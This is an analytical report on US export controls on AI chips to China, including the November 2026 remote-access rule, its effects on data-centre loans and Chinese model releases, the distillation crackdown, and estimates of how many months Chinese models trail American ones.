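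Their $27 billion is still small by American standards. It would cover Anthropic's compute spending for about eight months at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Even if Chinese companies could spend all of their planned $139 billion at American prices, they would add only about a sixth as much compute as the United States. Tencent's example suggests that they would invest more if they could buy freely. But the three largest listed companies have no spare cash left, so Chinese companies would have to borrow much more or persuade investors to keep funding businesses that earn a tenth as much.

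## What happened when access was cut

If a developer is limited by compute, losing chips should make its next model later or smaller. Chinese developers suddenly lost a source of chips in April 2025, when the US stopped unlicensed sales of Nvidia's H20, and again in November 2026, when it restricted remote access to chips abroad. Few models were clearly late after the first cut. The second disrupted data-centre lending within days, and several developers expect it to delay their models. As of early December 2026, though, the best-documented missed release date was for Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which was late partly for another reason.

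### The H20 halt of April 2025

Nvidia said in its quarterly results that the new licence requirement had stopped it from shipping $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and would cost it about $8 billion in sales in the next. At an average price of $12,000, the lost sales come to about 875,000 chips, more than half the number Chinese customers ever bought. Their combined rated speed is only about 130,000 H100e, because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. BIS approved sales again in August, but China restricted imports soon afterwards, so the supply never really recovered.

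DeepSeek had the most widely reported delay, but neither the Financial Times nor The Information gave the loss of H20s as the main cause. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May 2025 mainly because it had tried and failed to train a reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The newspaper also reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascends after it released R1 in January, before the H20 halt. In June, The Information reported that the model was delayed because DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with its performance.

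Other developers kept releasing models. Moonshot's K2 came out in July 2025, three months after the halt. At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached while training V3, 10,000 H800s could have pre-trained K2 in about 11 days. The halt stopped only new deliveries, so developers could keep using the chips they already had, and Moonshot didn't need new ones for a run of that size.

Chinese companies could also replace some of the lost compute by renting chips abroad or buying smuggled ones. Sellers in China sold $1 billion worth of banned chips in about three months after the halt. At the prices in known smuggling cases, that would come to 40,000 to 56,000 H100e, or at least 30% of the rated compute lost, though some of those sales would have happened without the halt.

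The H20 is mainly an inference chip, so losing access to it should have affected cloud services before it affected training. This may be why Tencent had trouble getting chips in 2025 while its president, Martin Lau, said it had enough for training. The halt is therefore decent evidence that Chinese companies would have bought more chips, but weak evidence about how fast they could train models.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

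Renting had long been legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that the export rules did not cover cloud computing. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that they already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but renting remained legal.

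The new rule has two main licence requirements. One applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if only the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there, and it covers indirect access, such as renting through an intermediary.

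"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and run as one. At the speed DeepSeek reached, 760 chips would take about five months to pre-train a model like V3 and 15 months to pre-train one like V4-Pro. A small developer could still do useful work below the threshold, but Tencent's contract for 15,000 Nvidia B200s in Japan is about 50 times that size.

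The other requirement applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Exporters need a licence for these countries even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The US government can add countries to the list and says it may impose import restrictions or other penalties if a country tolerates evasion.

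The rule is not a complete ban, because BIS will review applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, and the remote-access requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose what to show users. ByteDance and Alibaba both run them, so they may be able to keep some foreign chips for that work.

The rule has several dates:

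| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2026 | BIS announces the rule |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the text for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for some shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90-day period ends for data centres that already had Chinese customers |

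Under the rule, a data centre that was already providing significant compute to Chinese companies has until February to get a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". Chinese developers therefore did not automatically lose their rented chips in November, but from then on they could not count on getting new ones.

Some operators may cut off Chinese customers before February. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals, which gives operators a reason to be cautious.

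The rule is a better test than most policy changes because its timing probably had little to do with when Chinese models were due. ABC News reported that the administration issued it after a scandal at Nvidia. But the rule was long awaited, and some companies may have prepared by signing contracts early.

### Loans, customers and rental prices

Lenders reacted before most developers did. On 18 November, a day before the rule took effect, The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (2026) reported that banks had paused a loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use remotely. At $40,000 each, the full US$480 million would buy 12,000 B300s, or roughly 30,000 H100e.

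On the same day, Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Citi and JPMorgan had added export-control terms to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, which the investment firm Bain Capital owns. A week later, the Chinese financial site 中财网 listed the troubled loans in *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026):

| Borrower | Loan | Reported effect |
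|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Banks delayed their checks on the project |
| Aolani, a Singapore cloud company | $480 million | Banks asked further questions |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank dropped out |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund withdrew |

These add up to $7.75 billion, which rounds to the $7.8 billion total in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Bridge's project alone accounts for 85% of it. Faisal notes that no lender was reported to have cancelled a deal.

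By 4 December, more lenders were asking borrowers to prove they had US licences before drawing money to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Much of the lending could resume if BIS grants licences quickly. Otherwise, operators will struggle to finance sites that depend on Chinese tenants. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier, has already paused its plan to sell shares in the United States.

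Malaysia has a lot to lose, because it attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported that projects relying on Chinese demand for AI were at risk. Some Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers instead. An American tenant would also make chips easier to get, because of the exemption for US companies.

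The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 later in November, according to an index cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One would expect prices to fall if Chinese customers stopped signing new contracts and left more chips for everyone else, but the drop is small, and new data centres or weaker demand elsewhere could also explain it. The price also doesn't show what Chinese developers would pay if they were allowed to rent freely.

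### Delays that have happened and delays that companies expect

Most of the evidence about models consists of forecasts, several from anonymous sources. The table separates these forecasts from what the companies had done by late November 2026.

| Developer | What had happened | What it or people close to it expected |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, but released GLM-5.4 | GLM-5.5 in the first quarter of 2027 or later |
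| Moonshot | Released K3 in July, on its usual schedule of about six months | A year or more between major models if it loses all overseas compute |
| Tencent | Released Hy4 flash in the week of the rule | A longer wait for the next version of Hunyuan |
| Alibaba | Released Qwen4-Max in the week of the rule | Slower cloud growth, with the effect on Qwen still unclear |

Tencent made the clearest public statement. On an earnings call on 18 November, Lau said the company would need longer to train the next version of Hunyuan, its family of language models. He said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and affected both rented and self-built capacity abroad. 凤凰网 reported that Tencent had released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months in 2026. A gap of four or five months would therefore be a visible slowdown, although Tencent decides what counts as a major version.

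Lau's warning is more believable than his reassurance in 2025, because a company president usually has no reason to alarm shareholders. But Tencent could use the warning as an excuse if its next model is late or disappointing. TMTPost also quoted Lau as saying that training was becoming much more efficient every year, which could make up for some of the lost compute.

Tencent expects little effect on its cloud business. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said that this business mostly runs existing models (inference) and that Tencent could do this on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). This fits the evidence that Chinese chips are much easier to use for inference than for training. If Tencent moves more inference onto them, it can keep more of its Nvidia chips for training.

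Alibaba was less definite about its models but expected more damage to its cloud business. It warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested that cloud revenue growth could slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45%, before returning to 50% or more by 2028. Wu said it was "too early at this stage" to judge the effect on Qwen.

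Moonshot expects the time between its releases to double only if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. The rule could not have that effect until February at the earliest. On Moonshot's usual schedule, its next major model would be due around January 2027, so a delay would not be obvious until then.

The expected delay gives some idea of how much Moonshot depends on foreign data centres. If computing took up the whole six months between models, losing half its chips would double the interval to twelve. But some of that time goes to research and testing, which fewer chips would slow down less, so Moonshot would have to lose more than half its chips for the interval to double. By one estimate, Chinese firms as a whole get about 30% of their AI compute abroad. Losing that share would stretch six months of pure computing to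 about eight and a half. Either Moonshot relies on overseas chips much more than the average Chinese firm, or its forecast is too pessimistic.

Other reports of delays add little. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said US curbs were delaying Chinese models. But its examples are Tencent's and Alibaba's own forecasts, so it is not separate evidence. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) names DeepSeek in a subheading as another developer with a stalled flagship model. Without a planned release date to compare with, that is too vague to count as a documented delay.

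### The crackdown on distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time as the US restricted remote access to advanced chips. A Chinese developer that trains its model on an American model's answers could therefore lose both those answers and remote access to chips at once. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two measures together. If a Chinese developer is delayed, the delay alone does not show which measure caused it.

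The Business Times's account of GLM-5.5 partly separates the effect of the new compute limits from that of safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November. One person familiar with the matter said it was late partly because the safeguards had become more effective. Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year, but the same person said the new compute limits could push this into 2027. The safeguards therefore explain at least part of the delay that had already happened, while the delay blamed on the compute limits was still a forecast.

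The rule took effect on 19 November, and existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, so it could hardly have taken away chips early enough to make Z.ai miss a November release. The model's size may also have contributed. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as the model on which Z.ai based GLM-5.4, and developers often have trouble when they first train a much larger model.

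The two causes can also make each other worse. A developer that can no longer collect answers from a stronger model has to get its training data elsewhere. It can pay people to write the data, which is slow, or have its own models attempt each task many times and keep the best attempts, which takes a lot of inference compute. Better safeguards against distillation would then increase the compute a developer needs just as the rule makes compute harder to get. In that case, it may be impossible to say how much of a delay each measure caused.

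Better evidence should come after February 2027. If lack of compute is the main problem, developers that relied heavily on foreign data centres should slow down more than those with enough chips in China. If the safeguards are the main problem, companies that used distillation more should slow down more. Moonshot's forecast is useful because it concerns only the loss of overseas compute, but it is still a forecast, and the people who made it may want the rule relaxed.

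### Whether the curbs speed up China's chip industry

Opponents of export controls often argue that they force China to build its own chip industry faster. Lau made this argument on the November call, saying the controls would "speed up" domestic development. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) agreed that the restrictions give China more incentive to develop its own advanced chips, but said the restrictions were reducing its access to such chips in the short term.

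Part of the argument is convincing. Money that would have gone to data centres in Malaysia can go to Huawei or to T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, and these companies can spend it on new designs and on reserving production. The effect on software may be just as important, because Huawei's programming tools should improve faster if more of China's best engineers have to use them to train models.

Alibaba says this is already happening. Wu told analysts that the company had made more progress with domestic computing power than it expected and that T-Head's current chips could fully support training very large models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it has a strong reason to praise the chips. Even if Wu is right about their quality, production will ramp up only in 2027 or 2028 by his own estimate.

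More demand will not help much before then, because shortages of memory and advanced wafers already keep Chinese chipmakers from meeting existing demand. Extra orders will raise prices first and can increase production later, if the money pays for new factories and those factories can get the machines they need.

China already had strong reasons to develop its own chips before November 2026, and its government was steering companies towards them. The new rule adds to that pressure. To replace the roughly 1 million H100e they rent abroad, Chinese companies would need about as much compute as all Chinese chip designers are likely to produce in 2026, on top of what the companies already planned to buy.

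Huawei has grown since 2022 partly because it successfully stockpiled foreign parts and evaded the controls, though opponents of the controls often cite that growth as evidence that restrictions backfire.

The November rule may also make it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad. Foreign foundries and packaging companies must presume that any advanced logic chip a customer orders is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. Designers that still use foreign factories, as Baidu's Kunlunxin reportedly did with Samsung, could then have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. The US is also considering further limits on sales of chipmaking equipment and AI memory to China, which would directly restrict the supply of Chinese chips, regardless of demand.

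## How far Chinese models trail, and how much compute explains

In 2026, evaluators put the leading Chinese models between two and eight months behind the best American ones. If a model's ability depended only on how much compute its country had, the lag would be about two years. The actual lag is probably shorter mostly because Chinese developers can learn from American ones.

### How evaluators measure the lag

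Evaluators measure the gap in months by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model with downloadable weights, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level at the start of September, so Kimi was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

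The measured lag depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi was 52 days behind on 23 October, when customers could first use it online, and 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so an average over several months is more informative than the lag on a release date. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate.

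Government evaluators have found longer lags. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

Several other estimates cover only cybersecurity, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, the day Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, so it doesn't account for that model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro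 performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi had matched an Anthropic model from June.

| Evaluator | Date | Chinese model | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | broad | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | best open-weight models since January | broad | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | broad | about 6 months |
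| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | broad | 93 days |
| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | cybersecurity | 4 to 5 months |

A nine-month figure that also circulated in late November was a forecast. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models "may fall behind" by up to nine months. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be nine months behind at the start of June 2027 if nobody had released a better open model by then.

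Most of these comparisons are between open and closed models, and Chinese developers make the best open ones. Those comparisons would exclude a stronger Chinese model with unreleased weights. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi.

### The lag that compute alone would predict

The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, a ratio of 7.2. If American compute grows 2.5 times a year, the time since the United States had as much as China has now is

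lag = ln(7.2) ÷ ln(2.5) = 1.97 ÷ 0.92 = about 2.2 years

This figure is crude, partly because it is based on countries' stocks of chips rather than the size of their training runs. Comparing training runs gives a longer predicted lag. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, American developers reached V4-Pro's scale about 2.4 years before Grok 4, in early 2023. V4-Pro came out in April 2026, more than three years later. But the largest run doesn't always produce the best model. OpenAI, for example, used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

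The formula also assumes that both countries' compute grows at the same rate. China's has been growing more slowly, so the predicted lag should be getting longer, but the measured lag shows no clear sign of lengthening. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

The formula's most important flaw is that it leaves out improvements in methods. A Chinese developer in 2026 can use everything researchers have learned since 2024, so it needs much less compute than an American developer needed in 2024 to get the same result.

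### What rented chips and shared methods explain

Including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raises their compute to about 19% of America's. This reduces the predicted lag to ln(5.3) ÷ ln(2.5), or 1.8 years, so renting explains about four months of the difference between the predicted and observed lags.

Shared methods explain much more. Moonshot says that K3 uses training compute 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did a year earlier. Suppose that all developers improve at this rate and learn of each other's methods immediately. Physical compute grows 2.5 times a year and each unit of it becomes 2.5 times as useful, so effective compute grows 6.25 times a year:

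lag = ln(5.3) ÷ ln(6.25) = about 0.9 years, or 11 months

If new methods take six months to reach China, the lag is 14 months.

Moonshot's figure covers one company's models, but research on the whole field gives a similar rate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 for language models tested on two standard collections of text. They fitted a statistical model with separate terms for model size, training data and year, and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Their 95% range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives a predicted lag for China of 8 to 13 months. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to the improvement in performance than better methods had.

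A later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), suggests that developers with less compute may benefit less from the same methods. The researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured the effect. Together with a review of other research, these experiments could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain. Further experiments indicated that much of the rest came from methods that help more at larger scale, especially the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If newer methods behave the same way, American developers benefit more from them than Chinese developers do, and the predicted lag should be longer than 11 months.

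Efficient Chinese designs shorten the lag only if American developers don't use them too. To reduce it from 11 months to the four months that Epoch AI measured, Chinese developers would need to be almost three times as efficient as American ones. An analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) says Chinese labs cut the complexity of attention calculations by a factor of ten because they had less compute. But attention is only one part of a model's computation, and American developers have adopted Chinese methods before, so a lasting advantage that large seems unlikely.

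### How much distillation explains

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers kept up largely by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of setting up over 24,000 fake accounts and collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation and called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. The agencies also said distillation had reduced the companies' spending on research and compute, ExecutiveGov reports. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

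Distillation on this scale could not have replaced pre-training, because it involved far less text. Even if each of the 16 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, the total would be 160 billion, or 0.5% of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro.

It could still matter a great deal in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. A relatively small number of good worked examples can improve a model at this stage. Post-training accounts for some of the latest Chinese gains. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) likewise describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3.

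Chinese developers' progress after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation gives some idea of how much they had depended on it. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes more than two quiet months for Chinese developers, which some people took as proof that they could not progress without American models' outputs. 佘 treats Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which followed, as a counterexample. Moonshot had already attributed K3's progress to its own designs, including a new form of attention.

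K3.1 Pro weakens the argument that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation, but Moonshot could have trained it on answers collected before the new defences or obtained despite them. Moonshot's explanation doesn't rule out distillation either, because a company can invent a new design and still train it on another company's outputs. The partial link between the defences and the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 suggests that distillation matters more to some developers than to others.

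*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 far behind the leading American models in cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, K3 scored 32.2% and the American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. A company collecting answers from the public versions would have had trouble getting good examples of such attacks, so one would expect a large gap if K3 depended on distillation. But a shortage of compute for training on hard tasks, such as developing exploits, could have produced the same gap.

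### Whether benchmarks make the gap look smaller

Some popular tests have become too easy to separate the best models. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. The table compares GLM-5.2's scores, out of 100, with those of two Anthropic models.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
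| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing reported software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | turning a software flaw into an attack | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

On the first two tests, all three models score close to the maximum, and the differences are within the margin of error. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 gets about half of Mythos Preview's score. CAISI created PortBench and has not published it, so developers could not have trained on its problems. But leaked answers on the other tests probably don't fully explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, because ExploitBench is public and has an equally large gap. The difficulty and length of the tasks also seem to matter.

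Chinese developers' own comparisons favor their models more than outside tests do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it launched K3. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

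CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in American leadership, but some of its testing choices favoured GLM-5.2. For the mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. AISI, in another country, also found that Chinese models were months behind, though it said its setup probably underestimated those models slightly.

A small difference in score can correspond to a long lag. Osmonbekov cites a Stanford report that put Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's in early 2026. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind. Epoch AI's average for the first months of the year was four months, so the choice of tests and models may change the estimate by a factor of two, though both figures are much less than two years.

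### Models that American companies keep to themselves

Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company finishes a model three months before releasing it and a Chinese company waits one month, the real lag is two months longer than the published one.

This could explain part of the difference between the measured lag and the 11 months predicted above. Epoch AI's average lag is four months, so explaining the whole difference would require American companies to hold their models back about seven months longer than Chinese companies do. Competition for customers makes that generally unlikely, but the gap between the best unreleased models could still be several months wider than any published comparison shows.

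Keeping a model private also limits what competitors can learn from it, because Chinese developers can't train on its answers. If American companies kept their best models private for longer, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to copy them.

### Where a shortage of compute may show up

A developer with few chips may be able to produce one strong model but have little capacity for anything else. 佘 notes that Chinese companies released only smaller "Flash" models between late July and K3.1 Pro's launch in October. In September alone, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. A shortage of compute could explain the difference, but so could the new defences against distillation.

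The Chinese models tested in mid-2026 looked weakest on long tasks. AISI tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such tests. It also could not tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

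Limited compute is a plausible cause of this weakness, because reinforcement learning on long tasks takes a lot of inference. But Moonshot seems to have made good progress without training a new base model. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro improved most on work that requires repeated coding, tool use and revision. By December, AISI had found that the model matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks.

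Prices are weaker evidence of a severe shortage. At list prices, AISI's longest test runs cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charges as much for K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, though half as much as Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5.

OpenAI spends far more on research compute than Chinese start-ups do, which suggests that the start-ups can test fewer ideas. The number of experiments each company runs would be the most direct evidence, but companies don't publish it.

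### The case that compute is the main limit

People who consider compute decisive can accept that the measured lag is short and still argue that compute determines who reaches a new level first. On this view, following takes less compute because the leader has already run the failed experiments, and followers can read its papers, study its products and train on its models' answers. The short lag would then be mostly a result of American progress, and Chinese developers could not keep up the same pace alone.

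The pattern of releases fits this argument, with Chinese developers repeatedly coming close to the leaders without overtaking them. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at release, three points behind Opus 5.5. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Changes to the index may account for some of the wider gap, but the best American models had also improved.

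In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman wrote that Chinese developers could still train leading models, but at a much higher cost, and that this would hold back Chinese AI development for at least the rest of the decade. Huawei's disclosed training runs had used several thousand chips, compared with hundreds of thousands in the largest American ones.

### The case that ingenuity has largely offset it

The opposing argument is that if compute mattered as much as its defenders say, China should not have been able to stay within eight months of the leader with a seventh of the compute. The lag has also remained short while China's share of compute has been falling.

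Amazon provides the best comparison. It is much richer than Moonshot, can buy any chip Nvidia sells, and is one of the five American companies that together own most of the world's AI compute. Yet its best open model, Ergo, was three months further behind than Moonshot's. This shows that having a lot of compute is not enough, though compute could still be important, since Amazon may have spent only a small part of its own on Ergo.

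Copying also takes skill: few companies have built models as good as K3.1 Pro, though anyone can read DeepSeek's papers and many companies have access to Claude's answers. For many customers, the remaining gap may not matter much. The co-founder of a company that tracks how businesses use AI told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are also pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of their constraints.

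The two positions differ most on what would happen if Chinese developers could learn less from American ones. With no shared methods, the simple model above predicts a lag of about 1.8 years. That is an extreme case, because researchers will keep publishing and Chinese developers now contribute many methods of their own. But if American companies became more secretive and blocked distillation, the lag should grow from the present few months towards the 11 to 14 months that the compute gap predicts. If it instead stayed at three or four months for a year or more, that would be strong evidence that Chinese developers are more efficient.
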